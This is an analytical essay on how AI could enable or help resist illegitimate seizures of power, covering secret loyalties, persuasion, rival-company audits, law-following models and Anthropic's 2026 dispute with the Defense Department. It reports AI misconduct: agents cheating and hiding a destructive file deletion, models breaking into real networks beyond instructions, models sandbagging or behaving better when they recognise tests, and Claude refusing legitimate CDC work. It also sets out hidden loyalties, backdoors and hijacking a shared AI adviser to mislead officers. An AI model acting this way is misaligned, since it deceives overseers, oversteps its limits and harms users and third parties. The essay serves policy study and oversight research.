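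This kind of control is limited because an AI system reading memos has only the information officials put in them. A civil servant who understands a subsidy programme better than the president does can still influence his decision by choosing what to report. Some people would welcome tighter control, since voters chose the president and not his staff. Rozenshtein rejects this argument because he thinks friction inside the bureaucracy may help prevent tyranny. His examples show that the tools exist, but not that any president has yet gained this much control.

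### Exclusive access to the best AI

Other people could use AI to stop an attacker if their AI were as good as his, but Davidson and colleagues expect fewer people to have access to the best AI. The cost of training the most advanced models keeps rising, so fewer companies may be able to afford it, and a government might merge their projects into one for security. Fear of misuse could also give managers good reason to keep abilities such as hacking and weapons design from the public and most employees, while a chief executive could insist on using them without supervision. Once AI does the research, the company no longer has to let human researchers use its best models, and researchers without that access lose the chance to notice what is going on.

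The company's rivals could fall behind very quickly. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. He compares this to the difference between GPT-2, which could barely keep to a subject, and ChatGPT. A competitor that started four months behind would then be trying to check a company with much better AI advice, as would any legislature or auditor that relied on publicly available models.

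A head of state might demand exclusive access to the most advanced AI on grounds of national security, and could then use it to find legal loopholes, plan campaigns and divide opponents. Slow executive coups usually involve many contests, and the leader does not win them all. Hugo Chávez lost a referendum in 2007 on changes that would have let him stand for re-election indefinitely, and did not win another until 2009. A president with far better advice than his opponents might lose fewer of these contests.

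So far, competition has kept control of advanced AI from becoming concentrated. Several companies had models of similar ability in 2026. Davidson and colleagues cite data showing that four groups built the most expensive models up to 2020, and more than twenty have built them since. Competitors can often reproduce a leader's results cheaply a year or two later, and thieves may steal a model. Davidson and colleagues still think the reasons to expect fewer developers are stronger overall.

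A lead in AI does not by itself give a leader control of troops, however. On AXRP, Davidson said it was much less clear that exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough for an executive coup by itself. He thought the leader would most likely use it to work out how to get loyal machines into the army and other critical institutions. Otherwise the leader would have to rely on what Davidson called more "sci-fi-esque" possibilities, such as secretly building powerful new weapons in automated factories. If Davidson is right, opponents would usually get a chance to object when the government decided whose orders the machines should obey, unless the attacker hid whom the machines would really obey.

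### Hidden loyalties

If AI systems were secretly loyal to an attacker, generals might believe they commanded an army of machines that the attacker actually controlled. Long before a coup, such systems could also give the attacker their best work and everyone else slightly worse work, or mislead opponents who asked them for advice. They could deliberately do badly in tests, so that nobody outside the plot knew what they could do.

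Davidson's claim that a loyal tenth of a military's AI systems might be enough for a coup depends on the other nine-tenths staying inactive, which is quite plausible. As what seems a sensible precaution against robots fighting each other in a constitutional crisis, engineers could design them to stand down whenever their orders conflicted. The machines would then behave like the battalion commanders in Singh's account of coups, who wait to see which side is winning. Buying systems from several suppliers makes it harder to corrupt all of them, but this prevents a coup only if some of the uncorrupted systems would act against it. Many people would be uneasy about machines that decide for themselves when to defend the government.

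In 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that developers could train AI systems to deceive users about their aims, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover. They distinguish a secret loyalty from a simpler back door, which makes a system misbehave when it receives a particular input. A secretly loyal system would have to pursue somebody's interests flexibly in situations its makers had not foreseen. Inserting such a loyalty into a major model would have taken so much technical work that other staff would probably have noticed. This protection weakens as AI takes over the work and fewer people see it.

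Detection could improve as fast as concealment. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Access is therefore likely to matter as much as skill, and the suspected company usually controls it.

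Repeating a test may add little if the attacker has already trained the system to pass that kind of test. If each test had an independent 5% chance of exposing the loyalty, 20 tests would expose it 64% of the time. After such training, the results would not be independent, and 20 tests may be no better than one.

### Moving faster than courts and elections

Defenders often need time more than strength. Maurene Comey waited fifteen months for a court to rule on her dismissal, antitrust lawsuits often take many years, and Americans elect a president only every four years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years while people and institutions still moved at about the same speed as now. At that rate, a fifteen-month wait like Comey's would span as much technological progress as twelve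 and a half years at today's pace, and a presidential term would span as much as forty.

If AI made events move ten times faster, defenders would have a tenth of the time to respond, as if they had to live through the past century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted about 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the American government would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Faster growth in an attacker's power would also give rivals less time to combine against him.

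AI systems that act quickly can bypass a country's leader as well as its legislature. Rozenshtein imagines an AI system that detects a foreign attack on the electricity grid, chooses a response and disrupts the other country's military networks, all within three minutes. The president learns about it at breakfast and the leaders of Congress later still. None of them had a say over this act of war, so they had less influence than whoever decided in advance what the system could do without approval.

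Neither politics nor the armed forces had sped up anywhere near tenfold by late 2026. An attacker would also have to do slow work, such as appointing loyalists, building machines and persuading officers to trust him. Institutions can act quickly when a breach is obvious. South Korea's lawmakers voted against martial law within three hours, and a judge blocked much of Trump's order against Perkins Coie within a week. Courts and legislatures are slowest when they have to establish what happened, so a fast attacker gains most if his actions are also secret or ambiguous.

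### Persuasion and doubt

An attacker who persuades enough voters needs little force, and opposition parties would suffer first. In some conditions, AI is more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI beat experts, including world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since experts who had been coached could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

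AI that persuades people in an experiment may not have the same effect in an election, because voters have to receive a message as well as accept it (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion measures its effect on people who have no choice about seeing the messages. If a conversation with AI moved opinion by 20 percentage points, but only one voter in twenty agreed to have it, the average shift across all voters would be one point.

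One percentage point can decide a close election, so AI persuasion could matter even if it is only somewhat better than the usual campaign methods. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But the opposition can use these models too, which could cancel the attacker's advantage unless the attacker has exclusive access to better ones.

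An attacker may also gain by making opponents less sure of themselves. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not increase it even when they were meant to. Such conversations would be a poor way to build a devoted movement, but they might work well for an attacker who only needs people to stay at home.

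In a military coup, officers' political opinions matter less than what they expect other officers to do, so these experiments may not measure the ability that matters most. Davidson and colleagues describe a coup in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters take control of it and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as seizing the radio station, and officers would already be used to trusting the adviser. A president who could still make a broadcast, as Erdoğan did in 2016, might persuade them otherwise.

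He would also have to convince people that the broadcast was real. In late 2018 President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke and disappeared from public view. When he gave a New Year's address on video, some critics said it was an AI-generated fake. A week later soldiers seized the state radio station and said the address had increased their doubts about his ability to govern. Their coup failed within hours, and experts who examined the video found no evidence of manipulation. Convincing fakes have since become far easier to make, so a leader who was free and in command could find it harder to prove that during the few hours in which officers choose sides.

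### When strikes and taxes lose their force

In August 1981 most American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers kept enough aircraft flying to defeat the strike. Strikers can force a government to give way only if it can neither replace them nor outlast them. Kapp could do neither during the general strike of 1920. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect unions to lose this leverage as AI becomes able to do their members' work.

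They argue that the same dependence has made governments take some account of ordinary people, even where nobody can vote them out. A state needs workers to tax and officials to carry out its orders. It also needs police and soldiers, and cannot safely antagonise them or do too much harm to the communities they come from. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informers. Yet when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. AI could give a similar government much better surveillance and a police force with no friends or relatives among the protesters.

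The same problem could arise more slowly through tax. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can often ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues, like Davidson and colleagues, fear that a government funded by taxes on AI could do the same. This prospect is still distant. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60% of US output for more than a century, so a government that impoverished its workers today would soon ruin itself.

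The comparison with oil is also open to dispute. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over very long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Established institutions may likewise protect a country that becomes rich from AI. If a handful of AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would depend heavily on them. That would make their owners powerful rivals to a president, but would also put them in a better position to take power themselves.

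Workers who supply the chips, electricity and data centres that AI needs could gain leverage until robots can do their jobs too. A strike by these workers might do more damage than a strike by everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken these defenders without anyone plotting it. Companies and governments might replace people one job at a time because machines were cheaper or better, and each decision could look reasonable to everyone involved. Generals, judges and party leaders who would fight a rival's attempt to seize power might not resist these changes, because they might see no rival behind them. Some of them would be approving the changes themselves.

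## How AI could strengthen these defenders, and what rival AI companies have done

AI could also make defenders more capable. If AI can replace the soldiers and officials an attacker would otherwise need, it can let a newsroom, a parliamentary office or a rival company do work that once took hundreds of people. But defenders need access to good models and useful information to put into them.

### Rivals with comparable models

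If two companies have equally good models and an attacker controls one of them, the other can help his opponents plan and find weaknesses in systems he might break into. It can also recognise a dangerous new ability, because its own researchers may have just discovered the same one. This help depends on the second company staying close behind. If AI takes over the companies' research and progress speeds up as much as Davidson thinks possible, a competitor four months behind might have little to offer.

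A company can also let defenders use a new model first. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Project Glasswing to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company briefed senior officials before anyone outside it could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. Early access lets organisations repair flaws before an attacker has a comparable model to find them. The head start has to be long, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. If a government's systems have 200 serious flaws and engineers repair 99% of them in time, two remain. Anthropic also chose who received the model, and a company planning a power grab could withhold access to leave its opponents exposed.

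### Legislatures, courts and journalists

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their best capabilities with several independent groups, and governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. A legislative committee's staff could then use a model to compare thousands of appointments, contracts and draft rules, and notice if they all put power in the same office.

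But an AI model cannot analyse records that the executive refuses to hand over. The inspectors general whom Trump dismissed had a legal right to look inside departments, and computing power cannot replace that right. Journalists have a similar problem because they depend on leaks, and an attacker who replaces his staff with AI leaves fewer people to leak. Courts would speed up the least, because even if a judge with a good model could read the evidence in an afternoon, both sides would still need time to reply.

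A legislature that gets its AI through the executive could also lose it quickly, at the moment it most needs independent advice. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), an executive agency that buys for the rest of the government, announced an agreement to offer Claude to all three branches. Six months later, on the president's orders, the GSA told federal departments that it was suspending Anthropic's models on its AI platform.

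### Companies that inspect each other's models

A company's own AI can't be relied on to check its newest model for a secret loyalty, since each generation may have passed the loyalty on to the next. A competitor's AI is a better auditor because it has no reason to protect another company's plot. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing the model, its training data and the code used to train it. Two companies could use their AIs to audit each other in this way. If each company had an independent 5% chance of hiding a plot, the chance that both did would be one in 400. Even then, if the two models were loyal to different people, each would have good reason to expose the other.

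The risks might not be independent, since one government could put pressure on both companies, or one spy ring could infiltrate both. Companies also treat their models and training methods as secrets and would hesitate to show them to a competitor. A company that can ruin a rival by reporting a hidden loyalty also has a motive to invent one. An accusation would therefore need evidence that others could reproduce, such as a situation in which the model reliably acts for its hidden master. An outside evaluator might help them reproduce it.

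### Helping people act together

AI could make a slow executive coup like Venezuela's easier to notice. A model could keep a public record of changes to courts, appointments and election rules to show their combined effect, though people would still have to agree that this effect was unacceptable.

They would then have to act together. Suppose it takes at least 60 of 100 election officials to block an order, because the minister can replace any smaller group that refuses. Each could secretly promise to refuse if 59 others did, and a computer could hold the promises and reveal them only once there were 60. If each official had an independent 70% chance of promising, the total would reach 60 about 99% of the time, compared with about 18% if the chance were 55%. If the total fell short, the promises would stay secret, so nobody would be exposed for having made one.

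Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic discussed devices like this in *Information Escrows* (2012). Callisto, an American nonprofit, has used one to put survivors of sexual assault in touch if they name the same attacker. The basic device needs no AI, but a model could compare a new order with the acts that people have agreed to refuse, and alert them all at the same time.

An attacker would want a list of officials who are prepared to refuse. He could try to steal it, or fill it with false promises to refuse, so that the real refusers came forward too early and found themselves alone. Officials would use such a system only if they trusted whoever ran it, and they would have to decide whether they did before the crisis.

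### Models that refuse unlawful orders

If AI replaces soldiers who would refuse to fire on a crowd, the most direct way to preserve that check is to build AI that would also refuse. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever it suited the people they served.

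O'Keefe and colleagues think this matters most in government. An official who breaks the law for a president risks prison, and some refuse for that reason, but prison can't deter a machine. They would therefore place legal duties on AI agents themselves, without necessarily giving them a person's rights, and require developers to build agents that meet those duties. The duties would cover a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier proposals relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code, but today's models can read and interpret laws as written.

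Anthropic trains Claude on a related idea, set out in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. The document says that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, in a passage that the law-review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes. It also says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

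The constitution's test covers more than legality. The model also considers whether someone is gaining power by a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A president who dismantled checks on their power by technically lawful steps could fail this test but pass O'Keefe and colleagues' test. However, the constitution's test relies more on the model's judgement, which leaves more room for error.

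Claude is supposed to decline to take part in a power grab, but not to sabotage or fight the people giving the orders. This limits the damage if Claude has misjudged the situation, but it also limits the protection, because a few machines that obeyed could be enough to win if the rest stood aside. Anthropic's constitution covers the Claude models on general release, while the US military has used a separate version called Claude Gov.

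### Ways around a refusal

Whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusals. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi argues that it is too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, because the company still has a lot to learn. That is sensible, but it leaves few formal obstacles for an attacker inside the company. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing research should themselves refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone evade security. An attacker would then need people to do the work, and they might talk. But developers must be able to correct a model with mistaken values, and a model that resisted every change to its refusals would resist good corrections too.

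An attacker in government can also change the law, as Chávez did, so that a model that follows the law would help him. Developers could tie the model to the law as it stood on a certain date, but it would then reject later changes that a legitimate parliament made.

Strict obedience could also hold back reform. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens, when called on by an official, to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and many refused. Perfectly obedient machines would have made that law far more effective. Limiting a model's duties to the most important laws reduces this danger, but someone has to decide which laws those are.

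Models may also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

An attacker's AI systems might refuse orders too, but defenders cannot rely on refusals that nobody planned. A model trained to be wary of deception might also refuse to help defenders test another system for secret loyalties.

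### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In 2026 the US government punished an AI company for limiting what the military could do with its models, which tested how the company's competitors would respond. The limits covered mass surveillance of citizens and weapons that kill without human involvement. Both would be useful in a power grab, though nobody has shown that the government was planning one.

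The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which Trump's administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans when they wrote existing law.

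On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that he had "many other vendors to choose from" and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would either label the company a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even on work unrelated to defence.

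### Who supported Anthropic and who took the work

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the same day. The company says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it told the government it opposed the supply-chain label and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms. It also says it rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract permits all lawful purposes, and it bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or the department's own policy requires human control.

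OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because its models run in the cloud, it operates the safety filters, and its own staff stay involved. It also says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had been given no proof of any of this, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the protection against surveillance was weaker than OpenAI claimed.

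On 1 May the department cleared eight companies to run AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department said the companies had accepted "any lawful use", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had resisted that standard.

Microsoft had supported Anthropic in court seven weeks earlier. In its brief, Microsoft (2026) asked the judge to suspend the supply-chain label and said that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or be able to start a war on its own. It acknowledged its commercial interest, since it had built Anthropic's models into products it sold to the military and would have to rebuild them at once. It also warned that every contractor would now have to plan for the risk of a contract dispute ending in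 such a label.

Some employees went further than their employers. Two coalitions of technology workers urged their companies to refuse the department's terms as well (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, 2026). Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*, 2026). They included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026).

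Other supporters included former secretaries of the Navy and Air Force, free-speech groups and Catholic theologians. The largest union of federal employees also filed a brief, arguing that the government had used similar national security claims to punish unions, law firms and universities. The union had already been a target itself, and its brief is the kind of mutual help that Weingast's merchants and farmers need. In a related case in Washington, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from about fifteen groups for Anthropic and one for the government. No leading AI developer filed there in its own name, though technology trade associations did.

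Competitors and business partners objected to a punishment that the government might one day use on them, but they did not insist on Anthropic's limits. Taking the contracts looks like bandwagoning, or simply like business, and resembles what the law firms did when they tried to take Paul Weiss's clients. A more respectable explanation is that the companies thought an elected government should decide how its army uses lawful technology. AFPI, the institute that published Sherk's stories of obstructive officials, filed the only brief supporting the government. AFPI argues that a supplier may decline the work, but may not embed itself in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations.

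### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She found that the official case for the label was based on a four-page memo, mostly about Anthropic interfering with its models after delivery. The government had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

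The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in September, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the label reasonable because a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. The court rejected the claim of retaliation that Lin had accepted a month earlier, so an AI designed to follow the law would have had to decide which ruling to follow.

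In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive.

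MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its switch to other suppliers by June. A government lawyer said the department meant to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. The courts have so far protected Anthropic's right to trade with military contractors on other work, but no ruling could make the department accept Anthropic's limits.

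Competition among suppliers made it easy for the government to get around Anthropic's refusal. If each of eight suppliers independently had a 30% chance of accepting a demand, the government would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that would accept. Anthropic had more leverage where it offered something scarce. In April, while one of the two supply-chain labels was still in force, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. The government had likewise reversed its dismissal of the staff who maintained nuclear weapons.

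The dispute also showed a tradeoff in who should be able to interfere with military AI. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or switch it off after delivery, so the company could not disrupt military operations, but its limits on use were only written promises. OpenAI's filters and staff give it some practical means of enforcing its limits. The same access would be dangerous if the people running OpenAI attempted a power grab themselves.

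### Criticism between rival companies

Rival companies can also point out each other's weaknesses. When OpenAI announced its agreement, it said that other AI companies had reduced or removed their safety guardrails for national-security work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a news site then published what it described as a memo to staff from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissing the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

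A competitor loses almost nothing through this kind of scrutiny, so there will probably be plenty of it. Anthropic has lost far more by refusing the department's terms. Competitors' warnings are also easy to dismiss as marketing, which an attacker could exploit. The warnings would be more convincing with evidence that outsiders could check.

### One project or several

Some people want the government to merge the leading AI companies' work into a single national project, mainly for security. Davidson and colleagues think this would make a coup significantly more likely. A single project would have no domestic competitor with a comparable model to audit it or advise its opponents, and an employee who objected could not go to work for a rival. They would centralise only if it were necessary to reduce other dangers. If a government centralises anyway, they want the plan to include safeguards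 against a coup from the start.

Rivalry between AI companies is also a serious danger, because it gives them a reason to skimp on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses how careful to be, more care slows a team down, and the first to finish wins. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning. Letting teams know how far the others have got can also make it more likely, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has the most to gain from cutting corners. Defenders therefore face a tradeoff, because they want companies to be open about their progress so that none can build up a secret lead.

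Suppose that keeping several AI projects, rather than merging them, would halve the chance of an AI-enabled coup, which Davidson puts at roughly 10%. If a takeover by AI would be equally bad, keeping the projects separate is worthwhile only if racing raises the chance of an AI takeover by less than five percentage points. Nobody can measure either effect well enough to decide this way. A merger might not stop the race either, since an American project would still have Chinese competitors, which might speed up in response.

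Governments could get some of the benefits of both arrangements. Competing companies could agree on common safety tests, which would reduce the advantage of skipping them. A single project could give the legislature, the courts and allied governments their own access to its models. It could also require several people from different institutions to approve any change to what the models refuse to do. The second plan depends on those people remaining independent, so a president who can dismiss them could undo it.

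### When AI helps defenders more

AI helps defenders most while armies and ministries still need people. A warning is useful only if soldiers, officials or lawmakers can act on it, and officials' promises to refuse an order no longer help once machines do their jobs. The balance could therefore shift towards attackers even if everyone had equally good models. An opposition party might use AI to predict what a president will do and still be unable to stop an army of machines that obeyed him. Rules about whom autonomous weapons obey probably matter more than who has the best AI adviser.

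Which safeguards can work depends on how fast the attempt is. In a coup lasting a few days, an attacker has to use the AI he already has. A model trained to refuse might stop him, just as the officials Kapp inherited obstructed him, but a supplier's contract will not. In an executive coup that takes years, a president has time to replace a model that refuses. The Defense Department, for example, planned to take about seven months to remove Claude.

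Defending against a slow power grab therefore calls for limits that the attacker cannot avoid by changing suppliers. AI companies could all agree to insist on the same limits, but each would be tempted to break the agreement for a large contract, and competition law may restrict such agreements. A law binding every supplier and the government would remove that temptation, because no company could win business by offering looser limits. Lawmakers would have to pass it while they could still vote against a president who wanted the limits gone.

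## Who has a selfish reason to want AI aligned, and how the two problems compare

Almost everybody would lose if AI systems escaped human control, so in principle almost everybody has a selfish reason to press for alignment. The claim that power grabs are easier to prevent than misalignment depends on this support being weaker than it looks. It may well be, because people mostly act to prevent failures that would harm them soon, and those may not be the worst ones.

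### Failures that customers notice

Businesses want AI agents to do the jobs they are given, but agents sometimes cheat by appearing to succeed without doing what the user wanted. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A customer who lost a file this way would complain or change supplier, so developers have a good commercial reason to prevent such cheating.

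Customers can now compare how often AI models cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing results from its own safety tests, including one that measures cheating by agents across 25 scenarios. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the rates were 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, told TechCrunch he hoped companies would start competing on safety as well as ability.

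Differences this large suggest that a developer who wants less cheating can get it, but they don't show that customers are the reason some models cheat less. Google sells one model that cheats in 8% of runs and another, from its cheaper, faster line, that cheats in most runs. Some buyers may put up with cheating if the price is low enough.

People also complain in public. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects reports of misbehaving agents from programmers' forums and similar sites, and had published 3,607 of them, all unverified. An AI model classified about 43% as cases where agents did more than their users wanted and 17% as involving destructive actions. It rated nearly four-fifths of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Only 15 reports mentioned a hidden back door, but this is weak evidence of how common back doors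 are, because people can only report the ones they find.

### Failures that stay hidden

An AI system that behaved well only because it expected people to be checking would be far more dangerous than one that deleted files, and a customer could not tell it from an honest one. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained that if buyers can't distinguish a good used car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for the good one, so its owner has little reason to sell it. A developer who spends $10 million making sure a model has no hidden aims has the same problem, because customers can't see the difference.

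Public tests only partly solve this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, then repeated it with one added line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.1 cheated almost as often with the line (53% of runs) as without it (57%), but Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. The results, which peralice calls very tentative, come from a couple of days' work on a single artificial task. The experiment tested only the added line, which peralice picked from an earlier set of tests as the most telling change.

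If they hold more widely, though, a low rate in a league table could partly reflect a model's skill at recognising tests. Customers who chose suppliers by the table would then be paying for good behaviour under observation. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which stops developers from training on them but does not stop a model from guessing that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Testers also have to deal with ordinary cheating, which the UK government's AI Security Institute reports finding in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

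Some AI failures also harm people who aren't customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, and found it only in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

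In a separate test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access but was supposed to attack only a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those affected had no contract with Anthropic, so they could not punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Anthropic still investigated and published its findings, perhaps to protect its reputation. The fourth case suggests that a company investigates more thoroughly when it has to show its records to an outsider.

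A developer's own losses would also be a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could release a model six months early, but this would add a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $1 trillion. The company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $5 billion, and a purely selfish owner would go ahead if early release earned more than that. The threat of a lawsuit cannot properly deter somebody who could never pay the damages, which Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article. Owners might also lose their lives, but that risk may not deter all of them, since many climbers have accepted about a 1% risk of death to reach the summit of Everest.

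People not yet born cannot pay for safety. Their interests may matter enormously, but alignment's weak support can be explained without them. People alive now have ample selfish reason to want AI aligned. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that governments should spend much more on preventing disasters even if they count only today's population. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so reducing the chance that all 340 million Americans die by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $3.4 trillion. But each person has only a tiny share of that interest, which on Olson's theory makes a large group hard to organise.

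### What AI companies will pay for

AI companies have a stronger interest in alignment than most groups. They want products that work and staff who are proud of their work, and their directors don't want to lose control of their systems. Some of the most widely used safety research has also made money. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed how to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to teach them aims that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT helpful enough to sell. But a model trained on people's judgements learns what they approve of, which may include mistakes they fail to spot.

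Companies have less reason to pay for evidence that would convince outsiders. Anthropic's risk report concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment and were not confident Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

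This reason to feel safe is worrying because the developer is working to remove it. It also means a company can honestly report low risk for several years without having solved the problem, and customers would have no cause to object.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut parts of it, but did neither. A few weeks later, it made heavier use of its rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR share its broad conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

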